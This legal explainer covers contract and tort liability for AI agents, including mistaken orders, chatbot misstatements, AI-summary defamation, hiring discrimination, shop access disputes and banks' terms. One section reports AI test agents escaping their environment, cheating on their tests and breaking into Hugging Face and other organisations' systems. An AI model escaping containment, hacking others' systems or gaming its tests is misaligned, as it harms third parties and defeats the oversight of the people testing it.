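UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may give different outputs for the same input, as language models often do.

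Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14 of UETA. A court may not deny that a contract is valid solely because no human reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. A party can still raise other objections, for example that the parties' own agreement required a human to approve the order.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, perhaps in the rules of an online marketplace. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the parties' past practice. Earlier UNCITRAL texts were written on the assumption that businesses ran their own software, but the model law allows for systems that a third party runs for them. The firm would therefore count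 as the user of a purchasing agent that runs on its vendor's servers. The model law leaves any claim between the firm and the vendor to other law. The firm could not avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

Article 10 prevents a party from using automation as an excuse for breaking the law. The UNCITRAL guide extends this to breach of contract. If the firm's agent ordered the chairs correctly but then failed to pay the invoice, the firm could not blame the software.

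The rule that might rescue the firm is article 8, on unexpected actions, and it is optional. UNCITRAL printed it in square brackets, with a footnote explaining that it is there for countries that want a specific rule. During the drafting there was a view that existing contract law could handle surprises and that a special rule might interfere with it. Where a country does adopt article 8, the seller cannot rely on the order if two conditions are met:

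- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

If the seller knew that the firm usually bought 100 chairs, the firm has a good argument on the second condition. The dispute may then move to the first condition. The guide allows a court to consider what information the user had about the system, so the seller could point to the vendor's warnings that the agent makes mistakes. But if a general warning were enough to defeat the firm's argument, article 8 would protect almost nobody who uses a language model, even though the guide explains that such unpredictable systems are the article's main concern. The better reading is that the firm must have been unable to expect this particular order, even if it knew that some errors were possible.

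If the seller did not know the usual quantity and had no other reason for suspicion, the second condition is not met and the firm is bound. The firm might still be able to rely on national mistake law, because article 8 preserves it. In a country that adopts the model law without article 8, the firm can rely only on national mistake law, whatever the seller knew.

According to UNCITRAL, article 8 could defeat a claim that a contract exists or that it contains a particular term. It is unclear whether a successful defense would turn the order into one for 100 chairs. The firm might instead owe nothing, and a seller that wanted to keep the smaller sale would then need another basis for it, such as a new order.

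### Whose knowledge counts when both sides are machines?

These rules all depend on what the seller knew, but the seller may be relying on software too. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading judgment on this problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but by oversight did not update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges to match. That program had placed most of the standing offers on Quoine's exchange, so the offers gradually ran out.

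Six days later, because the market was thin, the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, whose software lacked market data and had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made completed orders irreversible.

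Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. Singapore law recognizes two versions of this defense. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside even if the other side only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that side also behaved unconscionably.

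Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The trial judge and the majority on appeal therefore examined the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of B2C2's software. The software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behavior reflected Boonen's choices. The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time of programming until the trades took place. Considering that whole period prevents a programmer from discovering a glitch, letting the software run to exploit it, and then claiming not to have known about the glitch when writing the program.

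The judges then had to decide whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the preset price, and meant to take advantage of that. They accepted that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the customers' mistake did not qualify, because it was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades. Quoine lost on the contract claim.

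One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He agreed that the common-law defense failed but would have set the trades aside in equity. He objected that the trial judge, whose approach the majority followed, had assessed Boonen's beliefs in advance, without regard to the actual trades or market conditions at the time. Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but a fundamental error. B2C2 itself treated them as an error at 6:15 the next morning, when it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. The majority found it artificial to imagine a human inspecting the trades when both sides had chosen a system without one.

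Under the majority's approach, the firm with the chairs would first have to show that it made a mistake about a term. The seller would say that the firm, like Quoine's customers, was only wrong to assume that a system would work. The firm could reasonably answer that the programs in *Quoine* did exactly what their designers programmed them to do, whereas the purchasing agent ordered a quantity that contradicted its instructions.

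The court would next consider what the seller knew. If a salesperson handled the order and knew that 100 was normal, the court could infer from the circumstances that the salesperson actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious would also count as knowledge. A salesperson who honestly assumed that the firm was expanding would not have actual knowledge. The firm could then seek relief in equity, but it would have to prove unconscionable conduct as well as carelessness. Singapore's rule is therefore harder on the firm than the American one, under which "reason to know" can be enough.

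The gap widens if software took the order. The firm's past purchases may have been in the seller's database without any employee looking at them. Under the majority's approach, what matters is what the people who programmed or ran the seller's system knew, and they may never have thought about this customer. Under the American rule and article 8, the firm could argue that a seller with those records should have noticed. Whether a company must check each order against its own database is likely to become an important dispute, because software can easily do this, while nobody would expect a busy clerk to do it every time.

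Mance's test would help the firm only if the mistake was obvious. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously a mistake, but a customer that usually buys 100 chairs might really want 1,000 at the normal price. If the seller did not know the usual quantity, the firm would probably lose under both the majority's approach and the dissent's.

It is uncertain how far *Quoine* applies to AI agents, because the Singapore Court of Appeal limited its reasoning to deterministic programs and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence. The engineers who trained a language model never chose a price or a quantity for chairs, so their state of mind is a poor guide to a particular order. The majority also referred to the knowledge of the person running the program, which is more promising because it concerns the business that put the agent to work. UNCITRAL considered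 a rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges.

### Settling the question in advance

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can avoid much of this uncertainty by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer model clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. They are preparing the clauses, in collaboration with UNCITRAL, for the European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts proposals for European law. The May 28, 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved. Parties could put the clauses in a framework agreement covering a series of orders, or a marketplace could include them in its terms for users.

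The basic clause makes each party responsible for what its own system does. The parties can add an exception for an "unexpected outcome", a phrase that has no agreed legal meaning. The draft offers three definitions, which would divide the risk of the chair order very differently.

| An outcome is unexpected if... | Seller knew the usual order was 100 | Seller did not know |
|---|---|---|
| it falls outside the limits or purposes set in the contract | Firm escapes only if the contract set a limit, such as 200 chairs per order | Same result |
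| the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the system and its permitted purposes | Firm probably escapes | Firm probably owes for 1,000 |
| it departs from the limits or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Firm probably escapes | Firm probably escapes |

These results assume that the contract releases a party from unexpected outcomes. The last definition favors the firm most, because the employee asked for 100 chairs and it doesn't matter what the seller knew. But the seller then bears the risk of an instruction it never saw, so a careful seller would resist this definition or charge more. The parties might still argue over whether a sentence typed to an AI agent "sets" an objective as the contract requires. A limit written into the contract is easier to prove, and both sides can program their systems to enforce it. Another clause in the draft has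 each party guarantee that its system's settings match any limits in the contract, so a firm that forgot to enter the cap could be in breach.

The draft also gives the parties four ways to handle an unexpected outcome:

- **Automatic release.** The party whose system acted is not bound.
- **Objection and review.** That party promptly objects, and the two sides may then decide together to release it. The seller could refuse, so this is closer to a right to ask than a right to cancel.
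- **Notice, with a choice to accept.** The party must promptly give notice that it rejects the outcome, but it may instead confirm that it accepts. The firm could keep the 1,000 chairs if it found a use for them.
- **Notice or lose the right.** If the party does not give prompt notice, it remains bound.

The last option suits goods that ship within the hour, because silence has a clear result. Under the third option, the draft doesn't specify what happens if the firm gives neither notice. Automatic release is the riskiest option for a seller, who may load the truck before learning that the order isn't binding.

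These clauses are for businesses. ELI adopted separate model rules for consumers on April 15, 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, 2025). The rules define a "digital assistant" as an AI-driven application that a consumer uses in transactions. They set design requirements for assistants and cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains one and the contracts made with its help (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). They are broader than the UNCITRAL model law, which leaves out the relationship between the user and the software supplier. They would not help the furnishing firm, which is a business, and like the model law they have no force until a legislature adopts them.

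EU law generally lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove a mistake. The right has exceptions, including for goods that spoil quickly, so it would be of little use to someone whose agent had ordered too many eggs.

The European Commission's work on automated contracts had not produced legislation by May 2026. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the two drafters of the business terms, includes a pilot project on "novel forms of contracting" in a list of European initiatives. According to the introduction to the business terms, legislation will take time because lawmakers probably have higher priorities, and the clauses are a quicker solution. Until there is legislation, a European firm in the chair buyer's position must rely on its contract with the seller and on the national law that governs it.

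## Who is liable when an agent misleads or harms someone else?

Suppose the furnishing firm's purchasing agent is bargaining with one furniture maker and writes in an email that a rival maker's chairs collapsed in safety tests. No such tests took place. The rival loses a sale, but it has no contract with the firm, so the rules on mistaken orders don't help it. It would have to sue in tort, the law covering wrongs outside a contract, such as carelessness and defamation.

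If a firm's AI agent sent a misleading email, the firm would not succeed by arguing that the software wrote it. Judges have mostly rejected that argument. Liability is much less certain under laws that require intent, because an AI agent can break into a computer without any human intending it to.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount afterwards. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* says the answer linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which contradicted it. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed C$880.

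In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated an agent's misleading statement as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly said something untrue, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Earlier cases had mostly concerned pre-programmed tools, and Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental development of that law.

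The phrase "separate legal entity", famous as Air Canada's defense, comes from Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case. In the key paragraph of the decision, reproduced in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), Rivers wrote that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers. Rivers took the airline's argument to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot just part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on it.

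Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on its site. According to Business Law Today, Rivers replied that a customer does not need to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

No court has to follow the decision because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. It also rests on negligence, so an airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might still win. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no reason to consider how much testing would be enough.

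A customer whose AI agent misleads someone could be in the same position as the airline. If the purchasing agent falsely told a seller that the firm's board had approved an order for 1,000 chairs, and the seller turned away other buyers, the seller would have a similar claim. The seller would still have to prove that it relied on the statement, which could be hard if only its own software had read the message.

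### Why "users can check" failed in Munich

Unlike Moffatt, who chose to use the chatbot, two German publishing companies were harmed by answers that Google gave to other people. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court Munich I ordered Google not to repeat specific false claims about the companies that had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the ruling as the first in Germany to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory content in these summaries.

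*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's system confused the publishers with other companies and linked them to scams and subscription schemes. The publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the output, according to *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

The main dispute was whether the statements in the summaries were Google's own or those of other publishers. German courts have generally held a search engine liable for other people's web pages only after it learned of an obvious violation. Google would have benefited from that rule if its summaries only passed on what others had published, and it maintains that they "reflect" information already on the web. But the judges found that the summaries contained independent claims and treated these as Google's content.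 *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the court's theory of liability as unusual, though it considers the falsehood itself ordinary.

Google also argued that users know AI answers may be wrong and can check them. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected this attempt to make users responsible for fact-checking. *The German Court Ruling That Proves Google Is Responsible*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that one reason was that almost nobody clicks on the sources. A forum post is weak evidence of what the judges wrote, but the reason is sensible because people read a summary to avoid reading the sources.

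Another problem with the defense, whatever weight the judges gave it, is that it relies on the reader to check, while the publisher loses business if the reader doesn't. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may affect what a customer can claim from its vendor, but the rival furniture maker never accepted such a warning and may never have seen the email.

The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It stops Google from repeating the claims but does not award the publishers damages. Google was set to appeal in mid-June.

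### When the vendor makes the employer's decision

The Air Canada and Google cases concerned software on the companies' own websites. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant supplied software that other companies used to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. According to the complaint, as summarized in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every employer rejected him, often within minutes and often before any human there had opened his file. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

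Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the company hiring. But the statutes on race, age and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

On July 12, 2024, the court let that argument proceed, as Seyfarth reports. Employers traditionally decide which candidates to reject and which to advance. The court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated this job to Workday, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If they did, Workday was acting as their agent and had to obey the same discrimination law. The court dismissed a separate theory that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers.

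The theory covers a vendor only if the customer has delegated decisions to it. An employer that sorts applications in a spreadsheet has not delegated any decision to the spreadsheet's maker. A vendor is more likely to be liable as its product takes over more of the customer's judgment, as AI agents are designed to do.

*Mobley* interprets employment statutes, so it would not directly govern a furniture dispute, but ordinary agency law leads to a similar result. A legal agent who commits a tort is personally liable to the victim, even when acting for a principal. If a purchasing service were the firm's legal agent, the rival furniture maker could sue the service as well as the firm.

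The court has not decided whether Workday was its customers' agent or whether its software discriminated. On May 16, 2025, it preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. This allows other rejected applicants aged 40 or over to join. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that the age statute doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. Two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way. In June 2026, the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software might rely on employment gaps, which can be a sign of illness, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary.

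### Laws against blaming the AI

California has barred by statute a defense similar to the one the tribunal rejected in the Air Canada case. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue in defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The section can apply to both the vendor and the customer, but it has no rule for dividing the loss between them.

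Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. It doesn't create a new claim, so the plaintiff must still prove an existing one, such as negligence. The defendant keeps its other defenses and may bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A vendor that can't argue that its agent acted alone can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Judges will have to decide how much the second argument differs from the first.

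The European Union has gone further, but only for some kinds of loss. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that recital 13, part of the directive's introduction, covers developers of AI. Software counts whether it runs in the cloud or on the user's machine, but free and open-source software supplied outside a business does not.

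In May 2026, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date of the new rules by a day. They cover products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may take into account that the product keeps learning after its sale. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for defects that arose after the sale, unless the cause was within their control, such as a software update or a missing security patch. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Manufacturers therefore gain little by arguing that an AI system changed or is too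 complex to explain.

The limits lie in who can claim and for what. The directive compensates natural persons, meaning humans, for:

- death and physical injury, as well as medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destroyed or corrupted data, except data used for professional purposes.

A family whose AI agent deletes its photo archive could therefore have a claim against the vendor, but the company whose agent deleted its production database could not. The directive would not have helped Moffatt, the Munich publishers or Mobley either, since none of them suffered any of the listed kinds of damage. The furnishing firm is excluded both because it is a business and because its loss is purely financial. National law on contracts and negligence still applies to such losses, though the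 vendor's contract may limit what a customer can recover.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

These rules let a plaintiff win without showing that anyone meant to do harm. Hacking laws, by contrast, depend on intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access, so it fits poorly when a purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's database without being told to. Ferguson calls the agent a tool, but that doesn't show that anyone intended the access.

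This happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models. Its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on a shared board (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during similar tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

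Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, suggested at the same hearing that if the reports on the incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment that contained "the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the actual reports do not read that way because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no human at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the statute as it stands.

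Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees in part. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, because after a second or third, a company knows what its agents can do. This is a good argument, but it seems to support a finding of recklessness more easily than one of knowledge. A company that runs another test knows there is a risk of a break-in, but that doesn't mean it knows about a particular one. The federal statute makes it an offense to cause damage recklessly, but only if the access itself was intentional.

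A 1991 case shows the same limit. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had crippled much of the early internet. Morris had not meant to do so much damage, but the court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers, not that he intended the damage. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had put their agents in an environment the agents were supposed to stay in.

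Two lawsuits now test ways around the problem. On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else's system to be accessed. The nonprofit isn't asking for money; it wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". AB 316 takes away a defense, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the obvious victim here was Hugging Face, not the nonprofit.

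California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought claims that depend less on intent. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That defense could backfire, because a danger the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee.

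### Three ways to fill the gap

Civil law offers three established ways to hold someone liable for a break-in that no human intended. The purchasing agent's entry into the supplier's database is a useful test case because the supplier could try to sue either the firm or the vendor.

Under **negligence**, the supplier would have to show that one of them failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. Ohm thinks existing tort law can handle much of the problem. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising the common law as "flexible and adaptable". Negligence law also gives firms a reason to take precautions, such as limiting which sites an agent may visit. But carelessness is hard to prove, because the supplier can't see how the vendor trained or tested its model. A small firm that bought an ordinary shopping agent may have had no reason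 to expect hacking, at least before the incidents of 2026. American courts are also often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so a supplier might prove carelessness and still recover nothing.

**Strict liability** makes a party pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. Ohm urged Congress to consider it where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims of such harm can do little to protect themselves, and a developer can spread the cost through its prices or insurance. But a developer that took every sensible precaution would pay as much as one that took none, and some useful products might never reach the market. Several senators at the hearing worried that tighter rules would help China overtake American companies. If the vendor always pays, the firm also has less reason to restrict what its agent can do. Ohm's version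 is narrow enough to avoid much of this, but it wouldn't cover a supplier whose price list was stolen.

**Employer-style liability** is closest to Ohm's comparison with an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Schneier's point that businesses would replace staff with software to escape liability is a strong reason to apply the same rule to AI agents. The rule would help the supplier's claim, because the agent broke in to get the firm a better price and so was plainly doing the firm's work.

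The objection is that this kind of liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and if the wrong requires intent, software has none to pass on to the employer. Courts could solve this with the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose, and ask whether the same conduct by a human would have been wrongful. They would then have to decide when an agent has stopped working for its user. Painter testified that the Hugging Face break-in was an offshoot of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests. OpenAI had set the tests, so the agents were arguably doing its work, but cheating defeated the tests' purpose. The rule could also be harsh on the furnishing firm, which would be liable to the supplier for conduct that only the vendor could have prevented, and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor for an indemnity.

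Negligence is the legal theory most likely to decide the next few cases, because judges can apply it without waiting for a legislature. Congress has begun to consider alternatives. The CLAIM Act, a House bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the hacking statute with an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose both criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the bill, describes different tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

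Under those terms, the furnishing firm would probably escape liability, since it had no idea that its purchasing agent might break into anything. The vendor would be at greater risk, because most developers of advanced models now test them for hacking ability and could hardly deny knowing about it. The bill's "should have known" standard is familiar from negligence cases, where the penalty is damages, but under this bill the penalty could also include prison.

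## Can shops and banks refuse a customer's agent or charge the customer for its errors?

A shop or a bank can generally refuse to deal with a customer's AI agent, by blocking the software or banning it in its terms. But an American appeals court did not let Amazon use hacking law against an agent that worked through the customer's own browser. In November 2026, several large American banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do. Federal law limits such terms for consumers. It probably protects someone whose bank login was stolen from an agent, but it may not protect someone whose agent paid the wrong person by mistake.

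### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a user who is logged in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then requests the page from Amazon as it would for a human shopper.

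Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop entering Amazon's sites covertly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November.

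Perplexity's main argument is that the agent merely stands in for the user. It compared the Assistant to an employee and accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's "right to hire labor", Payments Dive reports. Perplexity also said that Comet keeps login details on the user's own device and that Amazon wants to keep showing shoppers ads and sponsored results, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In its appeal brief, summarized in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), Perplexity argued that an agent shopping at Amazon acts no differently from a person with a browser.

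Amazon replied that food delivery apps and online travel agencies operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. This is a fair answer to the employee comparison, because a shop can also turn away a human assistant. Perplexity's argument better explains whose purchase it is than why Amazon must accept it.

On March 9, 2026, a federal trial judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that the order required Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to buy from Amazon. The judge accepted that customers had let the agent into their accounts but held that their permission did not override Amazon's refusal. That reasoning follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals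 decision. According to Mondaq, the appeals court held that a website may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, as Stockopedia reports.

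The panel rejected that view on August 4 and threw out the injunction, holding that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges read the word "whoever" in the hacking statute to mean a person, which rules out the Assistant. Perplexity's servers also never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make people who shop with an AI browser criminals. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet.

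The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, and they did not overrule *Power Ventures*. So a shop can still argue that when a vendor's own servers log in with the customer's password, the vendor is the one entering and the customer's permission isn't enough. The furnishing firm's purchasing agent could therefore be safe from a hacking claim when it runs in an employee's browser but expose its vendor to one when it places the same order from the cloud.

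### Refusing an agent by contract

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since used both those terms and technical blocks. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed." Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

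On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer hold.

A contract claim is awkward for Amazon because the people who agreed to its terms are its customers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could make claims against them. A shop is unlikely to sue its customers, but it might close their accounts. To sue the agent's vendor, it needs a contract that binds the vendor or another legal theory. Ropes & Gray mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone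 else's property, in this case servers.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not hacking. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Goldman warns that if every website can enforce a ban in its terms, people may become liable for visiting a site without first checking whether they are allowed to. But Goldman also says websites need some power to exclude visitors, because some automated traffic is hostile. A ban that the agent can read and that the shop backs with a technical block seems fairer than one placed deep in the terms.

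Suppose the furniture seller's terms forbid AI agents and the firm's agent logs in anyway. The seller can block the agent or close the firm's account. The ban probably doesn't release the firm from the order for 1,000 chairs, because a seller can usually overlook a customer's breach and hold the customer to the sale. The ban may even hurt the firm, since a judge has less reason to excuse a mistake by software that the firm agreed not to use.

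### Banks shut out outside agents

Banks face a greater risk than shops from an agent that logs in as the customer, because it could empty the account. Bank of America told CNBC on October 14, 2026 that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that the bank thinks a human should approve money leaving an account. The bank is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

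JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab announced limits on outside AI agents in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Citi said it does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions in its digital services. Customers can still let certain approved services read their account information, which is much less dangerous than letting them spend money.

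On October 22 Axios reported that large banks were detecting unauthorized agent activity inside customers' accounts. An Axios reporter quoted in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* said that in many cases customers had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms. A bank cannot easily enforce a ban on software that logs in with the right password, as a customer would.

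In November, banks began to set out in their terms who pays if an agent gets into a customer's account. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes the banks' warnings as covering mistakes by AI agents. The Korean report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) says that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, and holds the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. It says PNC and Citizens followed JPMorgan and Bank of America in changing their terms, and that a change at Wells Fargo is due on November 24.

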